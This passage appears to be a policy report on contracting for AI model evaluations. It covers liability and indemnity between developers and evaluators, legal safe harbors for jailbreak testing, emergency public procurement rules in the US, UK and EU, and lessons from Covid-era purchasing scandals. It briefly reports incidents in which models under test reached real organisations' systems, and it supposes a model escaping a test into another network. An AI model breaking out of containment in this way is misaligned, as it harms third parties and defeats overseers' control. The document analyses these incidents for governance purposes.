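| Cap, plus an uncapped indemnity from the developer | Developer pays $2 million | Developer pays $2 million |
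| Evaluator covers the first $500,000 and the developer indemnifies the rest | Evaluator's insurer pays $500,000, developer $1.5 million | Evaluator's insurer pays $500,000, developer $1.5 million |

An indemnity doesn't bind the logistics company either. The company can still sue the evaluator, which then has to recover the money from the developer, so the indemnity is worth only as much as the developer can pay. It should require the developer to take over the legal defence from the start, before legal bills ruin the evaluator. It must also be exempt from the liability cap, or the developer would have to cover only $150,000 of a $2 million claim.

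Evaluators have a good case for asking developers to bear most of the cost. The developer asks for the test, supplies a model with its safeguards reduced, profits from the release and usually has far more money. But if Irregular had held a full indemnity, its customers would have paid for a fault in Irregular's own test environment, and Irregular would have had less reason to prevent another. Making the evaluator responsible for the first $500,000, as in the last row, preserves some of that incentive without threatening the evaluator's survival. The developer can reasonably refuse to cover damage that the evaluator caused on purpose or by knowingly ignoring the containment rules.

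This arrangement works only if the evaluator's insurance pays. The evaluator should get written confirmation that its policy covers damage done by a model it is testing, because some cyber policies mainly cover attacks on the policyholder. It should also check whether the policy's limit applies per event or per year. Irregular traces all the disclosures to one issue in one test scenario, while Anthropic counts three incidents in three scenarios. An insurer might treat these as one event or three, with very different payouts. A yearly limit could also run out if four developers' models caused damage through the same fault.

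Buying or extending insurance can take weeks, so the parties should settle it in the master agreement. A government institute may not be able to offer an indemnity. US federal agencies, for example, generally cannot promise to cover unlimited future losses, because they cannot legally commit money that Congress has not provided.

### Safe harbors and careless testing

Researchers who test a model without a contract may face legal claims from its developer. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, warned of claims for infringing copyright, breaching a contract or getting around technical controls. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarised a review of seven leading developers' policies, none of which offered comprehensive protection. Their terms of service did not let researchers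 jailbreak models such as ChatGPT or Claude, even to assess threats to national security, and those who did risked a ban or a lawsuit.

More than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbor in March 2024. They pointed out that many companies promise to protect people who look for flaws in ordinary software, and that the US Justice Department protects them too. Supporters also argue that a safe harbor would bring in more testers, with more varied skills, who do not depend on a developer's goodwill.

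An evaluator hired before a release has less need of a safe harbor, because its contract can authorise the attacks. But that permission may end with the job, so an evaluator that repeats its tests on the public version a month later may be subject to the same terms of service as everyone else. The contract should extend the permission to those later tests and bar the developer from closing the accounts of staff who carry them out.

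Critics can object that a legal safe harbor might protect careless testers. Nothing suggests that AISI or Irregular acted in bad faith, yet their tests reached real people's systems. If good faith excused a tester from all liability, the logistics company in the example would have to pay for its own repairs.

The law could avoid this by protecting testers from some claims but not others. The Justice Department's 2022 policy directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers who design their work to avoid harming people, but it does not stop victims from suing. A safe harbor for AI testing could similarly prevent a developer from suing or banning testers who contained their tests and promptly reported any problems, while still letting outsiders sue for damage. A developer's voluntary promise raises less concern, because the developer can give up only its own claims.

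Around the end of September 2026, US senators from both parties pushed to make the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Depending on how a law is worded, an evaluator could count as a user. Small evaluators might then refuse to run hacking tests unless developers agreed to cover them.

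### What developers have promised

In its August disclosure, OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testing, including how it identifies riskier evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review was also to cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. The list includes almost every containment term that the incidents show is needed, but it omits compensation.

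Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It promised to monitor test transcripts more widely and check its vendors more rigorously, but these commitments to improve its own processes do not indemnify evaluators.

Neither company has said publicly whether anyone compensated the organisations whose systems its models entered. Under an ordinary indemnity, a victim might wait years while the developer and the evaluator argued over who had left the connection open. A better contract would require the developer to pay the victim's documented repair costs within, say, 30 days and recover the evaluator's share afterwards.

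## How governments may buy quickly, and how they obtain AI evaluation

A public agency usually has to advertise work and compare bids before it can hire a red-teamer, while a company can hire one as soon as the two sides agree on terms. The public process can take longer than the time left before a model's release. The law makes an exception for emergencies, but an agency that simply heard about a launch late would struggle to use it. The agency has a much better chance of getting the work done in time if it set up a contract months earlier.

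### Why public bodies must compete contracts

Officials spend public money, so they have less reason than a business owner to avoid a high price, and they may be tempted to favour a friend or a familiar firm. Open competition makes both problems less likely because it gives suppliers a reason to offer lower prices and lets losing bidders challenge decisions that look unfair. Trade treaties also require many governments to give foreign suppliers an equal chance.

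The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all treat competition as the default. A direct award, which gives a contract to a chosen supplier without competition, needs a specific legal justification.

The main drawback of competition is delay. Under *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), the EU's main law on public purchasing, an open competition must normally give suppliers at least 35 days to bid. An agency that advertised for red-teamers 30 days before a launch would still be accepting bids on launch day.

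### The legal tests for an urgent purchase

The exception for "unusual and compelling urgency" is now section 6.103-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing. It was previously section 6.302-2, as Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 6 Crosswalk* shows.

Virtually all federal agencies already follow the new text, by adopting approved departures from the old regulation. But the government proposed the formal rule for this part only in June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) quotes a White House budget official who said in November that the whole rewrite was still "in the middle of being completed". Buyers should therefore check the number again before citing it.

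The table compares the American test with its British and European counterparts.

| Condition | United States | United Kingdom | EU member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of need | Serious injury to the government unless it can limit the number of suppliers it asks | Extreme and unavoidable urgency that makes the purchase strictly necessary | Extreme urgency, and only as far as strictly necessary |
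| Foreseeability | Not a separate condition | The agency could not have foreseen the urgency | The agency could not have foreseen the events behind it |
| The agency's own fault | Lack of planning is no justification | No act or omission of the agency caused the urgency | The agency is not responsible for the urgency |
| Competition | The agency must still ask as many suppliers as practicable | Even the shortened timetable for urgent competitions is too slow | The agency cannot meet the time limits for competitive procedures |
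| Length of contract | As long as the need requires, usually up to one year | Long enough to deal with the urgency | Long enough to deal with the urgency |
| Public notice | Justification within 30 days after the award | Notices before the award, before signing and after signing | Award notice within 30 days after signing |

Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, an American agency can cite financial or other injury, but it has to explain how much harm it expects. It cannot give poor planning or a shortage of funds as a reason. The one-year limit includes any options to extend and applies to contracts above the "simplified acquisition threshold", which an adjustment in October 2025 set at $350,000 for most purchases. The head of the agency can allow a longer contract in exceptional circumstances.

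Once an American agency meets the test, it may write its justification after the award if writing it first would cause unreasonable delay. The contracting officer alone can approve an award of up to $900,000. A larger award, up to $20 million, needs approval from the agency's advocate for competition, an official whose job is to challenge barriers to competition. A red-teaming job on a single model would probably fall under the lower limit, so the contracting officer could approve it the same day.

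Under older wording, agencies also did not have to announce an urgent contract in advance if waiting would seriously injure the government. This exception appears in Schwabe's *Redline Part 18 official and Part 18 revised as of 2025.6.13* (2025), which compares old and new text, so a buyer would need to check whether the current rules still contain it.

In Britain, the government's *Guidance* on direct awards, updated in March 2026, explains the urgency test with two examples. An agency that unexpectedly finds contamination on a building site and must remove it immediately may pass, but one that did not leave enough time to replace an expiring contract fails. The emergency contract can cover only what the agency needs to handle the emergency, and the agency must start a separate procurement for anything longer.

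British agencies have to publish more notices, but these need not slow them down. They first publish a transparency notice explaining why a direct award is justified, which they can do before choosing a supplier. They then publish a contract award notice before signing and a contract details notice afterwards. Most direct awards require a standstill of eight working days between the award notice and signing, but urgent ones do not. A supplier that objects has 30 days to bring a claim, from when it knew or should have known about the award.

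Urgency can justify hiring a supplier that the government has excluded from public contracts, for example over past misconduct. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, an agency may do this only if no other supplier could take on the work in time.

The European test is in Article 32(2)(c) of *Directive 2014/24/EU*, which binds member states' public bodies through national law. The European Commission buys under separate rules with a similar exception. In 2020 the Commission advised agencies to read the test narrowly and use it only for stop-gap needs, according to Local Government Lawyer's *The European Commission on public procurement during COVID-19*. The legal scholar Pedro Telles considered even that advice too permissive. In *Extremely Urgent Public Procurement under Directive 2014/24/EU*, he argues that an agency must meet every condition for each contract and cannot treat a long crisis as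 one unforeseeable event.

The Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in September 2026. The replacement would keep direct awards for emergencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Overhaul Of EU Public Procurement Rules* (2026). The EU institutions hope to finish negotiating by the end of 2027 (National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* (2026)), so Article 32(2)(c) will remain the test for some time.

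### A model release in 30 days

Suppose an agency learns on 1 March that a developer will release a new model on 31 March. The developer is willing to share the model, and the agency wants outside red-teamers to attack the model's safeguards. Can the agency hire them without a competition?

The agency can probably show that a competition would take too long. British law lets an agency cut the bidding period to 10 days in urgent cases, but with the standstill the process takes about three weeks. That leaves little more than a week to compare bids, set up secure access and test the model. The EU's fastest open competition has 15 days for bids and usually a 10-day standstill, which would leave five days for everything else. A contract signed on 26 March would give red-teamers little time to test the model, and the agency could fairly say so if a rival supplier objected that there was still time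 to sign one before the launch.

The foreseeability condition is much harder to meet. The agency may not have known the release date, but it knew that leading developers release new models every few months. Red-teaming before release has been common since GPT-4. A court would probably ask why an agency responsible for AI safety had no testers under contract, and not knowing the exact date is a weak answer.

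A surprising test result would only slightly strengthen the agency's case for buying quickly. If the developer discovered in early March that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the agency could say that nobody had expected this of that model. But developers' safety policies have named that danger for years, so the agency should have been ready for it.

The agency would have a better case if it had planned properly and then lost its supplier. Suppose its red-teaming contractor shut down on 1 March after a model escaped from a test into someone else's network. The agency did not cause the shutdown and could hardly have predicted its date. But a second shutdown a year later would be easier to foresee, and the agency would have to explain why it had no backup.

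American law is slightly more favourable because it does not make unforeseeability a separate condition. The agency would have to focus on showing harm to the government, which is difficult for a routine upgrade because the developer will release the model whether or not the agency tests it. Harm is easier to show for a model with strong hacking abilities, if the red-teamers' findings would let federal agencies protect their own networks before the launch.

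The American agency must also show that it did not cause the rush. If its staff received the release schedule in December but didn't ask for red-teamers until March, it cannot justify the purchase, however serious the danger, because it failed to plan. The same is true if they waited because they hoped for more money in the next budget.

On the basic facts, a direct award would probably be unlawful in Britain and the EU and hard to defend in the United States. If the agency did qualify for one, it could buy tests of this model but not a three-year testing programme.

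British ministers can also make regulations under section 42 of the Procurement Act that allow specified direct awards when this is necessary to protect life, health, public order or safety. The emergency can be foreseeable, so this power would suit a government that had ignored a real danger for too long, but according to the *Guidance*, ministers are expected to use it rarely. They would also have to make the regulations before any agency could rely on them, which would use up some of the 30 days.

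### Faster routes that need no emergency

A framework is the public sector's version of a master agreement. The agency holds one competition to choose suppliers and settle the general terms, then places short orders, known as call-offs, as it needs them. In the United States, orders under a suitable existing contract do not need another open competition if suppliers originally had a realistic chance to compete for that kind of work. For example, an agency could not buy tests for biological weapons knowledge under a general IT contract if no biology evaluator would have thought to bid for that contract.

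Some frameworks require the listed suppliers to compete briefly for each order. This could take several days, so an agency that expects rushed evaluations should ask for a framework that also permits direct orders. Proposed American rules would require agencies to consider existing government-wide contracts before creating new ones, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026).

An agency can also prepare for repeat work by announcing in its original tender that it may later buy similar services from the winner without a new competition. British law then allows such purchases for roughly five years, and the EU directive for three. A competition to test one model could therefore cover the next several models too.

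Purchases below a certain value avoid most of the British and European procurement rules. In a 2024 version of the *Procurement Act 2023*, the threshold for services bought by central government was £138,760, though the government regularly revises it. According to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regime* (2026), the Commission's proposal would set the EU threshold at €140,000, close to the current level. One short red-teaming job could easily cost less than that, but an agency can't split a €500,000 programme into four small contracts to avoid the rules.

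American agencies can use simplified procedures for small purchases, which normally means asking a few suppliers for quotes. Proposed rules would direct agencies to use them for commercial products and services worth up to $9 million, or $15 million in certain emergencies. If red-teaming counts as a commercial service, almost any single evaluation would qualify.

Research has its own exemptions. An American agency can publish a general call for research proposals and choose among them by scientific review, which counts as a competition. The call must be for basic or applied research. Developing a way to detect sabotage by AI agents would qualify, but running an existing test on a new model looks more like an ordinary service.

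The EU directive mostly exempts research services unless the agency pays the full cost and keeps the benefits for itself. Publishing the results can therefore help an agency qualify for the exemption. The proposed replacement would leave research services to a separate law, according to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regulation Replaces 2014 Directives* (2026). Britain exempts certain research contracts too, and also has a rule allowing direct awards for prototypes. An agency could use the prototype rule to have someone build and try out a new kind of test, but not to keep buying that test once it works.

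Some US agencies can sign "other transaction" agreements, which are legally neither ordinary procurement contracts nor grants. Most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply to them, so the two sides can negotiate their own terms on matters such as intellectual property. This appeals to firms that have never worked for the government. An agency can use these agreements only if a statute allows it to, and usually only for research or prototypes. They can still take months. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which relies on them heavily, has aimed to make awards within 60 to 90 days, so an agency with 30 days left would need an agreement already in place.

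British, European and American law all let agencies award a contract directly to a sole supplier, even when there is no emergency. A British or European agency must show that no reasonable alternative exists, and an American agency must show that nothing else would meet its needs. A European agency also can't write its requirements so narrowly that only its preferred supplier qualifies. This route could work for an evaluator with a unique private set of virology questions, but it would be much harder to justify for general red-teaming, which many firms can do.

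The FAR also lets an agency head skip competition when doing so is in the public interest, but the agency must notify Congress at least 30 days before the award. In the example above, the agency could sign the contract on launch day at the earliest.

The quickest route may be an agreement that involves no payment, because the agency then has no contract to put out to competition. A developer can lend the agency a model, or a university can share its tests in return for the results. As with unpaid research access at a company, the agency has less control over timing, and organisations that can't afford to work for free won't take part. American agencies also generally need a written promise from unpaid helpers that they will not ask for payment later.

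The agency may need one agreement for access to the unreleased model and another to hire people who can test it. Even excellent red-teamers hired through a framework cannot test the model if the developer does not give them access.

### How governments have obtained AI evaluation

The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, relied on outside organisations from the start. Its first partners, announced in September 2023, included ARC Evals (now METR) and the security firm Trail of Bits. The taskforce had few staff and was preparing for an international summit that November. It is unclear from the word "partner" whether the government paid these organisations, or under which rules.

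The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began by signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to receive their models before and after release. Stephanie Haven noted in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024) that the full agreements were not public. The institute's announcement also did not explain what would happen if a company ignored the evaluation results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made a similar pledge to Britain in 2023. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared any model before release.

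Under both the early-access agreements of May 2026 and the voluntary review scheme of June, an agency that receives a model still has to test it with its own staff or find outside evaluators some other way.

The American institute has found outside help in at least two ways. One was an agreement with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, to design new evaluations together. Developers could then have Scale run the tests and decide whether to share the results with the institute. This spared the government the cost of building its own testing facilities, which Scale presented as a major advantage, but it let developers withhold bad results. Scale's independence is also questionable because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

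The American institute has also paid for evaluations more directly. SecureBio (2026) described a contract for biological evaluations in Europe as its second major government contract of this kind, after an award from the institute. It did not state the award's value or how the institute chose SecureBio.

The EU's purchase of AI evaluation is the best documented. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, numbered EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, invited bids to help the Commission's AI Office assess powerful models. Five of its six lots each covered a type of risk, such as hacking or loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. Most of the work was planned in advance, including workshops, new private tests and regular briefings. But the risk lots also included "ad hoc and on demand services for complex evaluations", with red-teaming as one example. The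 AI Office can therefore ask for urgent help under a contract it has already put out to tender.

A consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors, and the work lasts three years. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*, lists the advertised budget as €1.8 million for this lot and €9.08 million for the whole tender. If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million, the six organisations would receive an average of about €100,000 a year each, enough for some useful tests but not for a large team on permanent standby.

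The competition took months. The Commission wrote the tender notice before August 2025, and FAR.AI reported its win in *From Discovery to Deployment*, its newsletter for the last quarter of that year. An agency that started such a competition when it heard about a new model would have finished long after the release. But the winners can now assess every major model released over three years.

The AI Office also has stronger powers than its American counterpart. The AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance and investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can restrict a model's availability. The consortium's work can therefore support enforcement, while an American agency with a voluntary agreement depends on the developer's cooperation.

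Direct awards can be slow too. In 2025 the British government used one to hire an organisation to recruit and pay the experts who write the International AI Safety Report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the transparency notice on 23 April (*International Resource*, 2025) and the award notice, with a value of £720,000 before tax, on 19 May. The contract did not involve testing a model or meeting a launch date, but an agency that took the same 26 days over a direct award in the 30-day example would have four days left for testing.

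| Arrangement | Route | Value | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Voluntary access agreements | No price announced | Not announced |
| US institute with Scale AI | Joint development agreement | No payment announced | Not announced |
| US institute with SecureBio | Government award | Not announced | Not announced |
| EU AI Office with FAR.AI's consortium | Competitive tender | €1.8 million advertised | Three years |
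| UK government, International AI Safety Report | Direct award | £720,000 before tax | 2025/2026 edition |

None of these arrangements is documented as an emergency award for AI evaluation. The EU held a competition, and the British direct award paid for a report. The announcements from Scale AI and SecureBio do not mention urgency or name the purchasing rule the American institute used.

An emergency award could still exist, perhaps for secret work. Anyone checking a particular contract can look in its official notice for the legal ground, which would be section 6.103-2 in the United States (6.302-2 for an older contract) or paragraph 13 of Schedule 5 to the Procurement Act in Britain. A missing American justification proves little, because agencies have to keep it online for only 30 days and can withhold it if publishing it would create a security risk.

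## How emergency purchasing has been used and abused

No emergency award for AI evaluation is on record, so the evidence comes from other emergency purchases, mainly those made during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020, governments skipped competition to buy vaccines that saved a huge number of lives, but also to buy surgical gowns that proved unfit for hospitals.

### Vaccines and ventilators

The British government set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, when nobody knew whether any Covid-19 vaccine would work. By the end of the year the taskforce had arranged to buy about 350 million doses of seven vaccines. On 8 December, Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial. Two parliamentary committees later called the programme one of the most effective in the history of British science and public administration.

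The UK's Vaccine Taskforce chose seven vaccines from different suppliers, based on four technologies, so it could succeed even if some of them failed. Its chair, Kate Bingham, had spent decades investing in biotechnology and recruited people from industry who could judge both a vaccine and the factory that would make it. An independent regulator checked each vaccine before the public received it, which limited the harm a bad purchase could do.

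The US government protected itself further in its contract with Pfizer. In July 2020 it promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only after regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Few suppliers could afford such terms, so the government paid some others in advance. It agreed to pay AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion for a vaccine that American regulators never authorised. A buyer that orders several unproven vaccines should expect to lose money on some of them, and the government's losses were small compared with the cost of a longer pandemic.

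The British programme still had critics. The government had appointed Bingham, who was married to a Treasury minister, without an open competition. The appointment turned out well, but nobody could have known at the time that it would.

Britain also bought ventilators quickly. Officials expected a serious shortage in the spring of 2020, so they paid several groups of manufacturers to work on different designs at once. The Treasury let the Cabinet Office spend more than £400 million with few of the usual controls, and the Cabinet Office later wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts it did not use. Hallett (2026), the chair of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded in *Module 5 Report* that these loose controls suited a project in which everyone expected some designs to fail. The controls that remained included procurement specialists working inside the design projects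 and Ministry of Defence analysts checking the manufacturers' costs.

### The high-priority lane

Britain had far more trouble with personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks and gowns. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the government awarded new pandemic contracts worth £17.3 billion by the end of July 2020. It awarded £10.5 billion of this without any competition, £6.7 billion directly through existing frameworks, and less than £0.2 billion through competitive bidding at the time.

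Officials had good reason to hurry, because countries were competing for the same equipment and prices could rise within hours. But most of the orders arrived too late for the first wave of infections, according to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

More than 15,000 suppliers offered to help. Some went directly to ministers, members of parliament or senior officials, who passed the offers on and then kept asking what had happened to them. In March 2020 the buying team set up a "high-priority lane" for these offers, partly to stop the calls from disrupting everyone else.

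A supplier in the lane had a dedicated caseworker, and officials aimed to contact it within 24 hours. They also gave it feedback that could help it improve a weak offer. The speed was an advantage because officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible once it was two weeks old.

By the inquiry's count, 54 of the 430 suppliers in the lane (about 13%) won contracts, compared with 160 of the 15,194 outside it (about 1%). The National Audit Office's earlier count showed a similar gap, with 47 of 493 suppliers winning contracts in the lane and 104 of 14,892 outside it.

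The lane's contracts turned out worse than the others. More than half had performance problems, compared with 39% of the other contracts, according to Knight in *Covid PPE frenzy squandered almost £10billion of taxpayers' money, damning inquiry finds*. After officials had finished their checks in 2023, 21 of the lane's 117 contracts (18%) still had a quality problem, compared with 19 of the other 257 (7%). Officials who worked on the lane told the inquiry that its higher success rate was natural because its offers were larger and more credible. But if the lane's offers had been better, or if officials had held all offers to the same standard, its contracts should have turned out at least as well as the others.

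The lane's average prices were also higher, but this is weaker evidence of favouritism. Officials may have signed more of the lane's contracts early on, when supplies were tightest, and the figures don't account for differences in the products.

Hallett found that nearly two-thirds of the people who referred offers had not checked the suppliers. Of the 36 people whose referrals led to contracts, 15 were connected to the governing Conservative Party and none represented another party. Politicians from other parties also made referrals. Officials rejected all of the roughly 20 suppliers referred by Rachel Reeves, then a Labour opposition spokesperson.

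The inquiry found no evidence of corruption or cronyism by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award contracts. A lawyer for bereaved families rejected that conclusion and accused the inquiry of failing to call crucial witnesses, according to Nation.Cymru's *Covid PPE procurement saw ‘vast’ £10 billion waste, inquiry finds*.

The lane cannot explain most of the money lost. The UK's governments wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion they spent on PPE, but the lane's contracts were worth £4.2 billion. A larger problem was that buyers often did not know how much equipment hospitals already had or how fast they were using it.

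Weak checks added to the losses. The government signed contracts worth £1.5 billion with 71 suppliers before it had a standard way of checking their finances and background. In 2020 the health department told auditors that only 0.5% of the equipment received had failed, but it later classified 3.86 billion items as unfit to send out. It estimated that fraud had cost it £256 million, of which it had recovered about £63 million by December 2024.

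### The 2022 ruling and PPE Medpro

Two campaign groups, Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged nine contracts with three suppliers. In *Good Law Project Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (O'Farrell, 2022), the judge ruled that the UK government's "VIP lane" for offers of protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic was unlawful because it breached the government's duty to treat suppliers equally.

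The ruling did not cancel any of the contracts. The campaigners had asked only for formal declarations that the awards were unlawful, and the judge refused them. She thought the same companies would probably have won the contracts without the VIP lane (Local Government Lawyer, 2022). Good Law Project's *High Court finds Government PPE ‘VIP’ lane for politically connected suppliers ‘unlawful’* (2022) quotes her as saying that "the illegality is marked by this judgment." By then the contracts were about 20 months old. Court cases can establish that an urgent purchase was unfair, but they will rarely finish soon enough to change who gets the work.

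PPE Medpro was a new company when it won, through the lane, a contract to supply 25 million sterile gowns. The department paid it almost £122 million. Before the contract was signed, one of the department's teams had described the gowns as "technically approved", according to the High Court's *The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro*. Nobody inspected the gowns until some time after they had reached Britain.

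In October 2025 the High Court found that PPE Medpro had breached its contract because it could not show that the gowns had gone through a validated sterilisation process. The department had lost its right to reject the gowns by waiting too long to inspect them, but it won the full price as damages, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court finds PPE supplier breached sterility requirements in £122m gown contract*. The court rejected its claim for £8.6 million in storage costs because the department had too little evidence.

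The department may never collect the damages. PPE Medpro went into administration, a form of insolvency, the day before the judgment, according to AGCC's *Baroness Mone's PPE firm hit with £122m damages order*.

The judgment was about a broken contract and did not find that anyone had committed a crime. The National Crime Agency has been investigating PPE Medpro since 2021. Michelle Mone, the Conservative peer who recommended the company, and her husband, Doug Barrowman, who led the consortium behind it, deny wrongdoing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has written a chapter on the company but cannot publish it until any criminal proceedings end, according to its *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026).

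### Public First

Hiring an AI evaluator is more like hiring Public First than like buying medical gowns. The British government chose Public First, a small research company, because officials already knew and trusted it.

On 27 February 2020, government communications staff needed to know by the next afternoon what the public understood about Covid-19. Public First already had focus groups booked for that evening on another subject, so officials asked it to change the questions. The next day they decided to keep using the company, after a strong recommendation from Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser and a friend of both the company's owners.

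Officials left no record of considering other companies. They signed the contract in June and backdated it to 3 March. It allowed for up to £840,000 of work, and the government paid about £564,000.

Good Law Project sued. In 2021 O'Farrell, who later ruled on the priority lane, accepted that the need was urgent enough for a direct award. The test for apparent bias was whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the decision-maker was biased. She held that the friendships alone did not meet this test. But she found apparent bias because officials had not considered any other research agency and had kept no record of objective reasons for choosing Public First.

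The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in January 2022 in *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (Burnett, Coulson and Carr, 2022). The judges reasoned that if the law let the government hire one company without competition, it could not also require a small competition to avoid looking biased. They also thought O'Farrell should have accepted the officials' unchallenged evidence, including one official's explanation that only two companies could do the work at that scale and speed, and that the government was using both.

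Good Law Project also argued that the six-month contract was too long and that the government should have used suppliers it already had under contract. The appeal judges rejected both points. They said that in an emergency an agency can choose the supplier it considers most suitable. The length mattered less because the government paid only for work it ordered and could end the contract early in some circumstances.

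The judgment helps a public body that has to choose an expert it already knows within a day. Knowing the expert does not by itself make the choice unlawful, and officials can explain their reasons later. But in this case officials gave their reasons in witness statements, during a case that lasted 18 months, when they could have written most of them down in half an hour on 28 February.

The decision also has limits, because it depended on a real emergency and on evidence that few others could do the job. An agency that hired a friend's red-teaming firm for a routine model launch would probably fail the urgency test before a court considered bias.

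### Two American cases

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's electricity grid in September 2017. The island's bankrupt public power company gave a $300 million repair contract to Whitefish Energy, a Montana firm that had two full-time employees when the storm hit and relied heavily on subcontractors. American utilities have mutual-aid agreements for such disasters, but the power company did not call on them until weeks later. Its managers said Whitefish had not demanded a large advance payment.

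The contract barred the authorities, including federal auditors, from reviewing the costs and profits behind Whitefish's labour rates. The power company cancelled it at the end of October, after Puerto Rico's governor demanded that it do so. A 2020 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the contract had not fully complied with federal law and programme rules. Whitefish came from the home town of Ryan Zinke, then the US interior secretary, which led to suspicions of favouritism. Zinke denied any role in the award.

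In the second case, the Department of Homeland Security itself cited an emergency at the border in 2025 to avoid a full competition for an advertising campaign worth more than $200 million. ProPublica reported that November that most of the money had gone to a company created days before it won the work. It also reported that a political consulting firm with ties to Kristi Noem, the department's secretary at the time, had worked on the campaign as a subcontractor. The department said that career officials ran its contracting and that it did not choose subcontractors. These ties are a fair reason to ask who influenced the choice, but they do not prove that anyone broke the law.

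Less dramatic problems may be more common. For its 2014 report *Noncompetitive Contracts Based on Urgency Need Additional Oversight*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked 34 urgent contracts at three agencies. Ten had lasted more than a year without the special approval this required. Eight of those passed the limit because officials extended them after the award. The GAO discarded another 28 contracts from its sample because agencies had wrongly recorded them as urgent.

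The main claims in these cases have very different levels of support.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The priority lane treated suppliers unequally | Proven in court |
| PPE Medpro broke its contract | Proven in a civil court |
| Someone committed a crime in connection with PPE Medpro | Under investigation; Mone and Barrowman deny wrongdoing |
| Ministers or officials awarded PPE contracts corruptly | Alleged; the inquiry found no evidence of this in final decisions |
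| The choice of Public First showed apparent bias | Accepted by one judge, reversed on appeal |
| The Whitefish contract broke federal rules | Audit finding |
| Zinke helped Whitefish win its contract | Alleged and denied |
| Political ties influenced the Homeland Security advertising work | Suggested by press reports; the department denies choosing the subcontractor |
| US agencies let urgent contracts run too long | Audit finding |

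### Faults and quick controls

Many of these emergencies were real, but officials had made some of them worse by waiting. In a Scottish case, the government ran short of road salt in an unexpectedly hard winter and bought more from a single supplier. Judges accepted that purchase but ruled against the government when it did the same the next winter, because the first shortage had made another one foreseeable.

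Delay can also occur inside an organisation. In July 2020 a British minister complained of having less than a day to approve more than £1 billion for testing laboratories, a deadline that nobody outside the government had imposed. The government had known for three and a half months that it needed more testing.

The National Audit Office also found that departments had not always recorded why they chose a supplier or how they handled possible conflicts of interest. In one case, officials signed a £3.2 million contract in July 2020 for work that had begun in March.

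Publication was worse, with the health department missing the 30-day deadline for 504 of 535 PPE contract notices. Hallett found no deliberate policy behind the delays, which came mostly from overworked staff copying data by hand. The delays still encouraged suspicion, including of officials who had done nothing wrong.

Each fault has a fairly quick control. The times in the table are rough estimates for a single contract.

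| Fault | Control | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable urgency | Record when staff first knew of the need, and start arranging a standing contract as soon as the emergency purchase is signed | 15 minutes for the record |
| Favoured referrals | Send every offer to one address, ask every supplier the same questions and hide the referrer's name from whoever scores the answers | Minutes per offer |
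| Missing records | Write half a page on the day, listing who suggested the supplier, who else was considered, the reasons for the choice and any personal ties | 30 minutes |
| Late notices | Draft the public notice alongside the contract and publish it on signing | 30 minutes |
| Extensions | Set an end date and a spending limit, and make someone outside the project approve any increase | None unless the work grows |
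| Late inspection | Name an inspector and a deadline before paying | A few hours, plus the inspection |
| Blocked audits | Remove any clause that stops auditors from seeing costs | Minutes |

Hiding the referrer's name won't work if the supplier mentions the connection in its offer. Even so, a shared list of questions would have made it harder for officials to treat a minister's recommendation as evidence that a supplier could deliver.

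Some controls take longer to set up, so the buyer has to prepare them in advance. Hallett recommends training a pool of officials in emergency buying and setting up a framework of approved outside specialists before the next pandemic.

### What a developer could copy

A private developer could use almost every control in the table. The half-page record would be particularly useful, because many people in AI safety know each other. If a developer hires an evaluator founded by one of its former employees, it should be able to show which other evaluators it considered and why it rejected them. An employee can still suggest a friend as an evaluator, but someone else should make the choice.

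The developer should also inspect the work early. The health department lost its right to reject the gowns because it waited to inspect them. A developer that first looks at an evaluator's transcripts after the launch may find that a broken tool ruined half the runs. Checking a small sample on the second day would leave time to repeat them. The developer should look only for technical faults at that stage, since it could otherwise use the check to pressure the evaluator over unwelcome results.

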